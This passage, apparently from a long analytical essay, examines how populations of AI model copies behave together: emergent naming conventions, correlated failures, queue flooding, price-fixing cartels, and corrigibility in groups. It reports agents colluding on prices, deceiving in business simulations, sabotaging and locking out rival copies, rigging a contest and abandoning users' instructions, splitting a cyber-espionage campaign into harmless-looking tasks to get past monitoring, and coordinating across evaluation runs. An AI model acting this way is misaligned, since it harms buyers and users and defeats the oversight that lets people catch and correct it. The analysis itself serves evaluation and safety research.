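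The number of copies with A rises by one if only the B copy switches, which has probability 0.52 × 0.52 = 0.2704. It falls by one if only the A copy switches, which has probability 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.2304. Otherwise it stays the same. Write ρ for the ratio 0.2304/0.2704, or about 0.852, and a for the probability that a copy starts with A. The usual formula for a gambler who bets until either broke or holding all the money then gives the chance that N copies all end up with A:

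P = [1 − (1 − a + aρ)^N] / (1 − ρ^N)

| Copies | 60% start with A | 50% start with A | 40% start with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 50% | 40% |
| 2 | 62% | 52% | 42% |
| 10 | 76% | 67% | 57% |
| 24 | 91% | 86% | 79% |
| 100 | 99.99% | 99.95% | 99.8% |

The same response to a mismatch amplifies a preference in the first column, induces one in the second and reverses one in the third. In the third column, groups of up to six copies end on B more often than not, and larger groups usually end on A. If both switching probabilities were 0.5, each column would keep its first value at every group size.

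Outcomes in small groups are noisy because a few lucky switches can end the game before A's slight advantage matters. Over 1,000 mismatches, the advantage adds an average of 40 copies to A's side, while chance typically moves the number by about 22 either way. Over 10,000 mismatches, the figures are 400 and 71. A large population has to go through many mismatches before either word can win, so the advantage outweighs chance. *When Is Collective Intelligence a Lottery?* (2026) uses terms from population genetics to describe the same contrast between drift, where chance largely decides the winner, and selection, where the group amplifies a weak bias.

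### The theory for infinite populations

Flint and colleagues also derived what an infinite population would do, using a mean-field approximation like those for ride-hailing fleets. Let xₖ be the share of copies whose memory has content k. The shares change according to

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢ xⱼ Pₖ(i, j)

The double sum covers every kind of encounter. A copy with memory i meets one with memory j at a rate proportional to xᵢxⱼ, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that the first copy has memory k afterward. The term −xₖ subtracts the copies that had memory k before their encounters. All the probabilities come from the stored table.

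Each copy still chooses at random, but in an infinite population the shares do not vary by chance. Everyone starts with an empty memory, so the equation has one starting point and leads to one outcome. This is why sufficiently large populations of the same model always behave alike. (A policy that treated both words identically would be an exception. The equation would keep it evenly split, and in a finite population luck would choose the winner.)

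Complete agreement on either word is a fixed point of the equation, a state that does not change once the population reaches it. If a few agents then dissent, the disturbance dies out when the largest eigenvalue is negative and grows when it is positive. For Llama, the preprint gives a largest eigenvalue of 0.255 for agreement on "straight" and −0.060 for agreement on "gay", so only agreement on "gay" is stable.

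For GPT and the White/African pair, both values are negative (−0.616 and −0.918), so a large population that already agreed on either word would keep using it. A population that starts with empty memories, however, always moves towards "African".

*In Search of Machine Normativity* (Anagnou and Salge, 2026) counts a regularity as a norm only if similar groups could have settled on different ones. By this definition, the same word can be a norm in a small population and not in a large one. Group size also affects how much one run reveals about the policy. Above the threshold, a single run shows which word the policy leads to. With three GPT copies, it takes about 100 runs for a rate of 59.9% to be two standard errors from an even split.

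### Tracing the outcome to the policy

*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2024), an earlier study by the same group, shows where an induced preference can begin. Copies of Llama 3.1 chose between the letters Q and M. They chose M 50.8% of the time on their first choice and 48.7% on their second, and neither figure differed significantly from an even split. On their third choice, they chose M 56.3% of the time.

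The cause was that the policy did not treat the two letters alike. A copy that plays M and meets Q, then switches to Q and meets M, plays M next with probability 0.848. Under equal treatment, a copy with Q and M exchanged in its history would play Q next with the same probability, but it does so with probability 0.451. Copies that have failed twice therefore tend to return to M but not to Q. As M becomes more common, it succeeds more often, and copies almost always repeat a letter that has just succeeded.

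A test of first choices covers only one of the 1,365 entries in the table, the one for an empty memory. A policy can therefore appear neutral on this test even when its other entries lead a population strongly towards one word.

The copies' points do not reveal the bias either, because a population that agrees on M scores the same as one that agrees on Q. A difference reward based on points therefore gives a designer no reason to prefer either outcome. Changing a single copy would also reveal little in a large population. In the invented game with 100 copies and even first choices, changing one copy's response to a mismatch would hardly affect the result, but swapping 0.52 and 0.48 in every copy would lower A's chance of winning from 99.95% to 0.05%.

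Flint and colleagues predicted what a million copies would do in the naming game from probabilities they had measured one copy at a time. For this game, then, Quadir goes too far in writing that no amount of single-agent evaluation would reveal such outcomes. A developer could look for the bias in a single copy by giving it each history and the same history with the two words swapped, which takes 682 comparisons. Averaging the two responses in each pair and making both words equally likely as the first choice would remove the policy's bias, so groups that agreed would settle on each word half the time.

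Three things make this harder in practice. First, the differences can be small. Unless the developer can read the probabilities directly, telling 52% from 50% by two standard errors takes about 2,500 sampled answers for one history. Second, the effect of each entry depends on how often its history comes up, which depends on what the other copies do, so the developer still has to simulate the group. Third, with ten words instead of two, there are about ten billion possible histories. When copies exchange ordinary text, nobody can list them all, and running the group may be the only practical test.

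### Do the models already know the game?

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, objected that the copies in the 2024 study may have been repeating text about such games from their training data. They gave 14 models the rules and asked whether the set-up resembled a known theory. Most models recognised a coordination game and answered that the best move after a success is to repeat it. Many also predicted that the whole group would converge.

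This is a good reason to doubt that the copies discovered the idea of a convention by themselves. It is less able to explain why they chose a particular convention, since the theory of coordination games doesn't favour M over Q. *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"* (2025) makes the related point that the collective bias appeared even when individual agents started out unbiased. Training data may still be the source of the lopsided responses. Flint and colleagues think it probably contributes to individual biases, along with later training and the wording of the prompt, but they could not separate these causes.

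For an operator, it makes little difference whether a model learned its responses from papers about games or from something else, because its copies would respond the same way in any deployment that resembled the game. A more serious doubt is whether many deployments resemble it. Flint and colleagues describe their game as deliberately minimal and warn that a model's biases may differ in a richer task. They found that groups still acquired preferences that grew stronger with size when copies could add short explanations to their choices, but they say that reversals need more testing. All four models were also over a year old when the study appeared.

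They also use "misalignment" narrowly, to mean that the group's choice differs from its members' preferences, not that it conflicts with human values. A population that settles on "gay" when its members prefer "straight" is misaligned in this sense, though neither word is a better answer in the game.

### Fixed partners and mixed models

In the main study, any copy could meet any other. *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations* (Passaro, Flint and colleagues, 2026) used the same stored policies but restricted which copies could meet, in networks of 1,000 to 100,000 copies. It excluded the two Llama word pairs that never settle in large populations. In 40 of the other 42 combinations of model and word pair, the same word won most runs in every network.

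Both exceptions were GPT populations. With free mixing, "she" beat "he" in 95% of runs with 1,000 copies and in every run with more. When each copy had four fixed partners, "he" won in 71% of runs with 1,000 copies and in every run with 100,000. The policy and the number of copies were the same, so the arrangement of partners alone reversed the outcome. Four fixed partners also reversed the result for tall/short.

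Fixed partners also changed the outcome for young/old, one of the unsettled Llama pairs. Populations never agreed on it with free mixing, but they agreed in every run when each copy had four fixed partners. Agreement disappeared again when the program kept reshuffling the partners. Copies that keep meeting the same few others can build up local agreement, which free mixing breaks up.

The effect of group size depends on the rules of the experiment. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) reports on a separate experiment in which each agent saw everyone's current choice, had no memory and received no reward. Larger groups had more trouble agreeing. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B and 80 for GPT-4o, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000, the largest group tested. A developer who doesn't know what the agents see therefore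 cannot assume that a larger group will be more uniform.

Flint and colleagues also left populations of different models for future work. In *Who Is the Influencer?*, Minegishi, Feng and colleagues (2026) mixed models from the same family, usually eight copies each of a large, a medium and a small one. They filled each model's memory with its own meaningless label and offered no reward for agreeing. In all seven families, the most capable model's label won most often. With two models and 12 copies of each, the larger model's label won between 67% and 83% of the time in the four families tested. When three models of similar size came from different families, no label had a clear advantage.

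These populations started in complete disagreement, so the experiment doesn't show whether the biases in the naming game survive mixing. But the explanation for its result also depends on how a policy responds to its history. A larger model repeats the most common label in its memory more often than that label's share would suggest, so other models' labels change its choices less. A large model's copies could therefore set a mixed group's convention without being the majority, even if no copy preferred any label at the start.

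## Markets and shared servers: copies that all act alike

Copies of a model do well in the naming game by choosing the same word, but acting alike can do harm in a market or on a shared server. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports experiments on groups of agents that run the company's Claude models.

In one experiment, Anthropic asked a group of AI agents to build a fantasy game in a shared code repository. In an early version of the experiment, 30 agents running the same model started at the same time, and 18 created a branch (a separate line of work) named "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop that left the subject open, agents in several runs titled their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". Another group was asked to make something impressive, and over half the agents built either a ray tracer, which draws images by simulating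 light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Although these agents could exchange messages, those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

Agents can easily avoid choosing the same branch name, for instance by adding their own numbers to it. The problem is more serious when they all make the same mistake.

### The arithmetic of correlated failure

A correlated failure is an error that many copies make together because they share a policy and a situation. Suppose that N copies each fail with probability p, and that the correlation between any two copies' failures is ρ. The expected number of failures is Np whatever the correlation. The variance of the number is the sum of each copy's own variance, p(1 − p), and a covariance of ρp(1 − p) for each of the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of copies:

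Var = Np(1 − p) + N(N − 1)ρp(1 − p) = Np(1 − p)[1 + (N − 1)ρ]

If 1,000 copies each have a 1% chance of failing, the expected number of failures is 10. The standard deviation is √9.9 ≈ 3.1 if failures are independent, √(9.9 × 100.9) ≈ 31.6 if the correlation between any two copies' failures is 0.1, and √(9.9 × 1,000) ≈ 99.5 if the copies always fail together.

| Correlation | Expected failures | Standard deviation | Chance that two given copies both fail | Chance of more than 60 failures |
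|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 3.1 | 0.01% | practically 0 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 31.6 | 0.11% | 9.2% |
| 1 | 10 | 99.5 | 1% | 1% |

The last column depends on how the correlation arises. Its figure in the middle row assumes that the copies meet a confusing situation about one time in eleven, that each copy then fails with probability 10.9%, and that none fail otherwise. Under that assumption, a service that can handle 60 failures at once, like the help desk in the blackout example, would break down more often with a correlation of 0.1 than with a correlation of 1. Far more copies fail together when the correlation is 1, but this happens only one time in a hundred.

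Testing one copy, or a thousand copies in a thousand unrelated situations, gives the same 1% failure rate in every row, because the correlation appears only when copies face the same situation. An easy way to look for it is to run other copies through a situation in which one copy has failed. They would fail 1% of the time if failures were independent, and 10.9% of the time if the correlation were 0.1. Even small correlations matter in large populations. With a correlation of 0.01, the standard deviation of the number of failures among a thousand copies is 10.4, more than three times the figure for independent failures.

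### Flooding a queue and defecting together

Anthropic also asked agents to manage job queues for a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon set up background programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. In one run, the system accepted 117 jobs out of 2.4 million requests.

In an invented example, ten copies compete for 100 job slots, which the system hands out in proportion to requests. If all the copies send the same number of requests, each receives 10 slots. If one copy doubles its requests, it receives about 18 slots (2/11 of the total). If every copy doubles its requests, each receives 10 slots again, but the system has twice as many requests to process. Rewarding each copy for its own accepted jobs therefore encourages flooding, while a difference reward based on the total number of accepted jobs gives no credit for the extra requests.

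The shared environment deserves as much attention as the policy, because a limit on each agent's requests would stop the flood whatever model the agents ran. Anthropic suggests a forum where agents agree on protocols, and expects its success to depend on the prompt and on how readily the model collaborates. But it gives no figures for a run with a forum, a request limit or a different model, so readers can't tell how much the policy contributed. It also doesn't break the requests down by agent. One program sending 30 requests a second would reach the total of 2.4 million in about 22 hours, so that total doesn't show how many copies were flooding the queue.

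Anthropic had agents play a repeated prisoner's dilemma and let them communicate. Each player does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both defect than if both cooperate. The agents all settled on the same strategy and defected at the same time, which sharply reduced their total reward but harmed no one else. Anthropic gives no payoffs or scores.

Take the usual textbook payoffs, where two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a lone defector earns 5 while the other player earns 0. A copy that considers only its own reward gains from defecting, since it earns 5 instead of 3 or 1 instead of 0. But if both copies follow a policy that cooperates with probability p, each copy's expected payoff in a single round is

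U(p) = 3p² + 5p(1 − p) + (1 − p)² = 1 + 3p − p²

which rises all the way to p = 1. The symmetric optimum is always to cooperate, and unlike the two taxis, the copies need no way to differ. Acting alike is therefore no obstacle to a good result in this game. The fault lies in the strategy that the copies share, and perhaps in the instructions or rewards that led to it. Telling the agents that the other players run the same model would test the prompt, and training them on the total payoff would test the incentive. Anthropic reports neither comparison.

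### Collusion among sellers

When copies compete in a market, cooperation between them can be harmful. Anthropic placed three to eight agents in a Bertrand game, where sellers of the same product set prices and buyers choose the cheapest. All the agents had the same wholesale cost, and each tried to maximise its own profit. Standard theory predicts that competition in a single round will push the price down to that cost.

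When the agents had a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. Anthropic then removed all direct communication. The agents still matched one another's prices to the penny, using a public price board.

Removing the channel is a useful comparison, but equal prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because competitors with the same costs would also end up charging the same price, though one close to cost. A better measure is how far above cost the price stayed without the channel, but Anthropic does not publish that figure.

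The incentive to collude may explain much of the result. Suppose 100 buyers per round will pay up to 15 for a product that costs each seller 10. If three sellers all charge 15, each earns about 167 per round. A seller who cuts the price to 14.99 earns 499 in that round, but nothing afterwards if the others respond by selling at cost. If all three keep charging 15 for ten rounds, each earns about 1,667. With eight sellers, each earns 625, still more than 499. A seller that cares only about its own profit may therefore have good reason to collude, whether or not its rivals are copies.

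Better credit assignment among the sellers would make this worse. In most of the earlier cases, the cross-effect terms discouraged a copy from harming others. Here the other copies are sellers who gain from a high price. Charging 15 instead of 10 earns the sellers 500 more a round and costs the buyers 500, so a global reward that counts only profits is higher under a cartel, even when a single seller would gain by leaving it. To avoid rewarding the cartel, the global reward has to include the buyers' losses.

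Anthropic could separate the policy's effect from the incentive's by giving the same profit goal to other models or to people. It could test the environment's effect by hiding past prices, so that a seller could not respond to a rival's price cut. The number of sellers varied, but the published account does not report results separately for each number of sellers.

### Three copies with incompatible instructions

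Anthropic based another experiment on behaviour it had seen in real use. Three copies of a model had to rewrite the same program on a shared server, but each copy's instructions named a different programming language. At first, each copy had no information about the others. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model.

Copies of every model soon assumed that the others' changes were deliberate obstruction. They sabotaged one another's work, disguised their own work and locked one another out of the server. Anthropic classified an episode as settled by force if one copy locked out the others, by passivity if all but one gave up, and by truce if all three agreed to a resolution. Copies of Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were still unsettled when time ran out.

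The task was the same for every model and all three copies changed together, so the different endings are evidence of a policy effect. The conflict broke out with every model, so its start has another explanation. No result could have satisfied all three instructions, and the server let each copy stop the others' work. Anthropic could test these causes by telling the copies about one another in advance, or by removing their ability to lock each other out.

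Mythos models often locked out the other copies before agreeing to a truce. A reward based only on how an episode ended would miss this harm and reinforce the lockout along with the truce. A truce can also leave users without what they asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the copies held a contest to see which programming language performed best. In one, the copy working in Rust looked for criteria that would seem neutral but favour Rust. It won, and the others abandoned their users' instructions.

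Every group consisted of copies of one model, so the experiment does not measure the effect of changing a single copy. Replacing one of three Opus 4.6 copies with Mythos 5 would show whether a single, more conciliatory agent can bring about a truce. It may not, since all three agents must agree to one.

Two of Anthropic's other experiments have better comparisons. In later versions of the game project, Anthropic varied the model, the number of agents (from 10 to 80) and the prompt. One prompt told the agents to form teams, another prescribed the teams' roles, and a third put one agent in charge. The results depended heavily on the model and little on the prompt. With 80 agents, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 opened 876 and 980 pull requests (proposals to add code to the project) and completed few of them. Newer models completed most of theirs. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents did so mainly by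 each working in their own files, while Sonnet 5 agents also shared files. This is good evidence that the policy affects coordination, although the finished games were poor with every model.

In the other experiment, groups of four copies had to choose between two options, with the decisive facts divided among the members. For comparison, a single agent was given all the facts, and it chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 copies did so in about 85% of 400 episodes, and groups of copies of the other models in 17% to 36%. Because the single agent did so well, poor reasoning about the facts can't be the main cause of the groups' errors. The cause is more likely how the copies share and weigh information.

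### Leaving out part of the training

Developers rarely report how a change in training affected a model's conduct in a market. One example comes from Andon Labs, which tests AI agents by having them run simulated businesses. In its Vending-Bench 2 test, a model runs a vending machine for a year. The Arena version puts several models' machines at the same location. Futurism reported that Claude Opus 4.6 formed a cartel there.

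Anderson describes Claude models lying and forming cartels in the Arena, and writes that these behaviours disappeared when Anthropic left certain training out of Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8 confirms that Anthropic had trained the previous model, Opus 4.7, in business skills and in resisting adversarial agents, and removed the training after finding that it contributed to dishonesty. However, that passage is about Vending-Bench 2, where the model has no competing sellers, rather than the Arena.

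Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) covers both tests. It reports finding none of the deception or power-seeking seen in earlier models, but Opus 4.8 still fixed prices, though less often.

The change also had a downside, as Opus 4.8 sent about 30 times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did and accepted prices about twice as high as Opus 4.7 negotiated. The same training had apparently taught the model to cheat as well as to resist cheating.

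This has two weaknesses as a test of a policy effect. First, Opus 4.8 may differ from Opus 4.7 in other ways, and Anthropic mentions no second version of Opus 4.8 with the training left in. Second, Opus 4.8 competed against GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in the Arena, so only some of the sellers had the new policy. Comparing a market of Opus 4.8 copies with a market of Opus 4.7 copies would come closer to measuring the policy effect.

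The prompt may also matter. *Andon Labs*, a web page about the company, quotes an Arena prompt in which only the most profitable agents survive the year. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi argues that the simulation is obviously a test, and that maximising profit in it may be no worse than lying in a board game. Andon Labs found that Opus 4.8 was often aware of being in a simulation. When it declined to do something unethical, it seemed to fear bad consequences, whereas the older Sonnet 4.5 had often cited ethics. Running the same models without the threat in the prompt would show how much of the behaviour the prompt causes.

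The improvement did not last. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5, released less than two weeks after Opus 4.8, again used deceptive negotiating tactics. In a separate set of business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the true rates were equal, chance would produce a gap at least this large about one time in ten. In five Arena runs with both models and GPT-5.5, only Fable 5 proposed price-fixing, which Opus 4.8 accepted and GPT-5.5 never did. How often a model joins a cartel therefore depends partly on which other models are in the simulation.

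A good result in a general alignment test does not guarantee good behaviour in a market either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 calls it the company's most aligned model to date on an automated audit of behaviour. But in a later Arena test, according to Vending Times, Opus 5 broke 11 agreements, compared with two for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

### Varied contexts and rival models

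Anthropic's groups were unusually uniform, and Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different contexts and will not all be Claude models. One of its experiments supports this by showing that copies that start alike can diverge once they have different histories and a way to divide the work. Anthropic gave 45 agents the same prompt to look for security flaws in 15 software projects, along with a shared forum. As they worked, the agents built their own tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw.

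But a shared event can make separate contexts alike again. Anderson points out that many agents work in the same environment, such as a company's code repository or a popular website. If something there leads one agent astray, it may do the same to the others.

Sellers running on models from different developers can also collude. Reece (2026) quotes TechCrunch's account of the Arena test with Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, in which all three paid $1.50 for a drink. Sol proposed a minimum price of $2.15, the others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. The agreement broke down because one seller could profit by breaking it, which could also happen among copies of the same model.

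Errors also appear to coincide across models, although the evidence comes from quizzes and older models. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 37 models on more than 12,000 ten-option questions and found 160 that every model got wrong. If errors were independent, the expected number would be about 0.02, even if each model missed 70% of the questions. Some of this overlap occurs because some questions are harder than others. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same answer and were marked wrong, but the paper traces this kind of agreement to flaws in the test, so the models may have been right.

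*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In one data set, a Google model and one from the company Writer did so 99.87% of the time, despite having no publicly stated connection. More accurate models agreed more on their errors.

The variance formula can be used to calculate how much mixing models reduces the standard deviation. Suppose an operator divides the 1,000 copies equally among four models, and the correlation between copies of the same model is 0.1. If different models fail independently, the standard deviation falls from 31.6 to √(9.9 × (1 + 249 × 0.1)), or about 16. If the correlation between copies of different models is instead 0.05, each copy is also correlated with the 750 copies of other models, and the standard deviation is √(9.9 × (1 + 249 × 0.1 + 750 × 0.05)), or about 25. The reduction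 is then less than half as large as it would be if the models failed independently, even though the correlation between models is only half the correlation within each model.

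## A thousand agents on one proof: testing and overseeing many copies

In a run that Anthropic described in November 2026, 1,000 AI agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. All the agents were copies of an early version of Claude Fable 5.2. One lead agent divided up the work, and the other 999 were helpers. Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, report that the team finished in 28.7 hours.

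Anthropic gave the team 60 statements to prove in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step. The agents used a shared database to claim tasks, leave notes and record finished work. The database gives identical copies a way to act differently, which the two taxis lacked. Once one copy claims a statement, the next copy to check the database can see that it is taken and choose another.

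Two earlier failures shaped the set-up. In the first attempts at the proof, months before, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Later, when about 100 agents shared one machine, Anthropic had to stop or restart more than half of the runs because the machine ran out of memory, disk space or processing power. This could have happened without any agent using an unusual amount. Anthropic solved the second problem by giving each agent its own virtual machine, which changed the environment but not the policy.

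The November run was much faster than the first complete proof, which Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) had announced in September. The first proof took 11 days and 13 million lines of Lean. The November team used a third as many output tokens and wrote a proof a seventh as long. It used a newer model, but almost everything else had changed too. The September project had dozens of agents, a platform built for formalising mathematics and a researcher giving directions. The November team had no such platform or direction, but it started with a list of milestones and 47 lemmas that the first project had already proved. Each project is a single observation, however many agents worked on it, so nobody can tell how much each of these differences contributed to the improvement.

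### What checks on single actions can show

Automated checks examined each agent's individual actions during the run. Such checks can catch an action that is harmful regardless of what the other agents do, such as deleting a colleague's files. They are much worse at catching harm that comes from many actions combined. For example, 100 agents can fill a shared disk with writes that each look reasonable.

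People can exploit this gap. Anderson describes a hacking group, GTG-1002, that used Claude to break a cyber-espionage campaign into tasks and passed them to other copies of Claude. The campaign got past Anthropic's monitoring because each task looked harmless on its own.

A monitor that pools the agents' records can detect changes too small to see in one agent's record, and this works better with copies of one policy than with a thousand unrelated programs because the same change tends to appear in many copies at once. Suppose that retries of failed requests normally make up 1% of each agent's actions, and something in the environment raises this to 2%. In a sample of 100 actions from one agent, the expected number of retries rises from one to two, a difference that could easily be chance. Across 1,000 agents, with 100 actions sampled from each, it rises from 1,000 to 2,000. If retries are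 independent, the standard deviation of the normal total is only about 31, so the increase is clear, but the monitor will detect it only if it counts retries.

A monitor that is another copy of the agent's model can be misled by whatever misled the agent. Suppose an agent does something harmful in 1% of tasks. If a monitor misses 5% of these actions, harm goes unnoticed in 0.05% of tasks. If the monitor is a copy and misses half of them, the figure is 0.5%. Anderson recommends that the monitor always be a different model from the agent, ideally from a different family, but says that using a different family is unusual in practice.

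### Why an ordinary trial gives the wrong answer

Before changing a product, companies usually run an A/B test. They give the new version to a random sample of users and compare them with everyone else. The comparison assumes there is no interference, meaning that one user's version doesn't affect another user's results.

The road from the mean-field example shows how badly a small trial can mislead. When a share m of the cars takes the road, each car on it receives 1 − m, and a car that stays at home receives 0. The current policy drives half the time, so the average payoff is 0.25, the best possible. Someone then gives 1% of the cars a new policy of always driving. The share on the road rises to 0.505, and the cars in the trial receive 0.495 each, against an average of 0.2475 for the others. The new policy appears to double the payoff, but if every car used it, the share on the road would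 be 1 and every car would receive 0.

A bigger sample doesn't help, as the table shows.

| Share of cars with the new policy | Their average payoff | Average payoff of the other cars | Average over all cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.495 | 0.2475 | 0.25 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 0.225 | 0.2475 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.1875 |
| 90% | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.0475 |
| 100% | 0 | – | 0 |

In every row that includes both groups, the cars with the new policy do exactly twice as well as the others. An analyst who looked only at that ratio would keep recommending the change until nobody gained anything from it. The fall in the overall average, shown in the last column, is a warning, but it is easy to miss early on because the average has dropped by only 1% when a tenth of the cars have the new policy.

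The third column is more useful because it shows that, at the same stage, the cars that kept the old policy have already lost 10%. Their policy hasn't changed, so the loss must come from the cars in the trial or from something else that happened that week. To tell which, the comparison needs other towns where no car has the new policy. When copies interact, the ones left out of a trial are worth watching as closely as the ones in it.

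### Experiments on whole populations

Ride-hailing companies have a commercial reason to care about this. Suppose a city has 100 cars, all of them busy, and two equal groups of riders. If one group gets a discount and books 60 of the cars, only 40 are left for the other. An A/B test would show 50% more rides in the discounted group, although the city's total has not changed.

One remedy is to randomise whole regions. If ten towns get the new policy and ten keep the old one, the roads in the first group yield 0 and those in the second yield 0.25. This comparison is correct if the towns are separate. Suppose instead that a fifth of the cars choosing whether to use each town's road come from a town with the other policy. The averages become 0.09 and 0.24, so the measured loss is 0.15 when the real loss is 0.25. In this example, the mixing understates the harm but no longer reverses the sign.

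Comparing whole towns gives a less precise estimate, because the trial has only twenty observations even though the towns may contain 100,000 cars. If the average payoff varies between towns with a standard deviation of 0.1 for reasons unrelated to the policy, the difference between two groups of ten has a standard error of about 0.045. The trial would easily detect the road's loss of 0.25 but would probably miss a loss of 0.03.

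The motorway researchers could have switched their whole fleet on and off at random times. Statisticians call this a switchback experiment, and companies such as Lyft and DoorDash use it to test changes to prices and dispatch. It needs only one city, but the length of the periods matters. If traffic takes 15 minutes to clear after each switch, dividing a 16-hour day into one-hour periods gives 16 observations, but the analyst must discard a quarter of the data. Four-hour periods lose only a sixteenth of the data but give just four observations a day. A switchback also misses effects that build up slowly, such as drivers quitting after a month under the new policy.

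Developers usually release a new version of a language model in stages, which lets them measure how the overall loss changes with the share of copies running it. In the road example, the loss grows with the square of the share of cars that have the new policy. It is 0.0025 at 10%, 0.01 at 20% and 0.04 at 40%. Extrapolating linearly from the first stage would predict a loss of 0.025 at full release, a tenth of the true figure. If the loss quadruples when the share doubles, developers have a good reason to stop and find out why. Where there is a threshold, as in the blackout example, even careful extrapolation may give no warning before the system fails. Developers can also randomise the share across regions, keeping some at 10% while others go to 40%, to separate the effect of crowding from other changes over time.

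Comparing two policies is easier in one respect with teams of software agents. A developer can run two complete teams on the same task, one with each policy, in isolated sandboxes. Neither team can then affect the other, and a shock such as bad weather doesn't hit only one of them by chance.

### Designing an evaluation for a group

Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) argue in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* that effects have to be assessed across the whole system, against the system's goal, and that bad behaviour by the components does not always produce a bad effect overall.

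For example, in the search for security flaws with 45 agents, Anthropic asked the agents to review one another's findings and had a separate agent decide whether each flaw was valid and new. Adding up the agents' own claims would have counted duplicates and mistakes. Anthropic then compared the team with agents that each searched a different part of the code alone. According to Anderson, the two arrangements did about equally well when measured by what the whole group found and adjusted for the tokens used, so the many messages on the team's forum were not evidence of a better search.

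The size of the group needs to vary too, since conventions among copies of Llama reversed once a population reached six. Spacing the sizes by a roughly constant factor, such as 10, 30, 100 and 300, covers a wide range. If cost is proportional to the number of agents, these four runs together cost 44% as much as one run with 1,000. It makes sense to include at least one size above the planned deployment, because deployments grow.

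The similarity of the copies' contexts also affects the result, because correlated failures appear only when copies meet the same situation. Copies can fail together because something in a shared environment affects them all or, as Anderson adds, because a bad idea spreads from agent to agent. A developer can separate these causes by testing four groups of copies, one for each combination of a shared or separate environment and an open or closed message channel. Filtering messages might help if copies fail together only when the channel is open, but it won't help if they fail together in a shared environment with the channel closed.

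Random assignment is important here because agents partly choose which other agents they interact with. When OpenAI agents broke into the company Hugging Face, some cited their peers' participation as a reason to go on. Their peers may have influenced them, but the message board may also have gathered agents that were inclined to misbehave anyway. Anderson points out that an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for ways to cheat. In a contained test, a developer could give a random half of the agents a board with the same messages and compare the two halves.

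To confirm that the policy is the cause, the developer has to change it. In a team of four, the developer can replace the copies with a new version one at a time, measuring the outcome before the first replacement and after each one. The change after the first replacement is the one-copy effect, and the total change after all four is the policy effect. The intermediate results show whether the improvement builds gradually or appears only when the last old copy is gone. Retraining the same model without a suspected part of its training is an even better test.

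Copies of a model can influence one another's evaluation runs. The UK AI Security Institute reported in August 2026 that copies of Claude Mythos 5 had used public code repositories to coordinate across evaluation runs, and had used accounts that other agents had created. An evaluator who treats such runs as independent will be too confident in the result. If each pair of 100 runs has a correlation of 0.1, their average is only as precise as that of about nine independent runs.

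### Group tests in system cards

A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model. In late August 2026, Anderson found only two kinds of test for groups of agents in system cards: the Claude Opus 5 card's basic tests of what several agents could do together, and Vending-Bench Arena.

There have been signs of change since then. In its September 2026 card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of catastrophic risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", because recent disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The incidents made public that summer included those at Hugging Face and the UK institute, where agents had coordinated. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a review of the November card, Mowshowitz (2026) titles one section of the alignment chapter "The Anti-Swarm", which suggests that group behaviour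 now has a place there. Dedicated tools are also appearing, including *ORBIT* (2026), a framework for evaluating the safety and security of multi-agent systems.

A market simulation and a few team tasks still cover only a small part of what copies do together. A developer could cover a good deal more with modest effort by rerunning existing single-agent tests with several copies in one environment.

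### Agents that accept correction alone but not together

Oversight depends on being able to stop or correct an agent, and researchers call an agent that allows this corrigible. In *The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game*, Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond (2026) prove that a group of corrigible agents need not be corrigible as a group.

They start from *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), a model with one agent and one human. The agent can act at once, wait for the human's decision, or switch itself off. Acting has a value u to both of them, which the human knows and the agent does not. Switching off is worth 0. The human sometimes makes mistakes and approves the action with probability

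1 / (1 + e^(−u/β))

where a larger β means a less reliable human. If the agent believes that u follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ, it prefers to wait whenever

|μ| ≤ σ² / (2β)

An agent that is unsure of the value gains from the human's knowledge. If it is confident enough, it expects the human's mistakes to do more harm than the knowledge does good, so it acts without asking. With σ = 1 and β = 1, the limit is 0.5.

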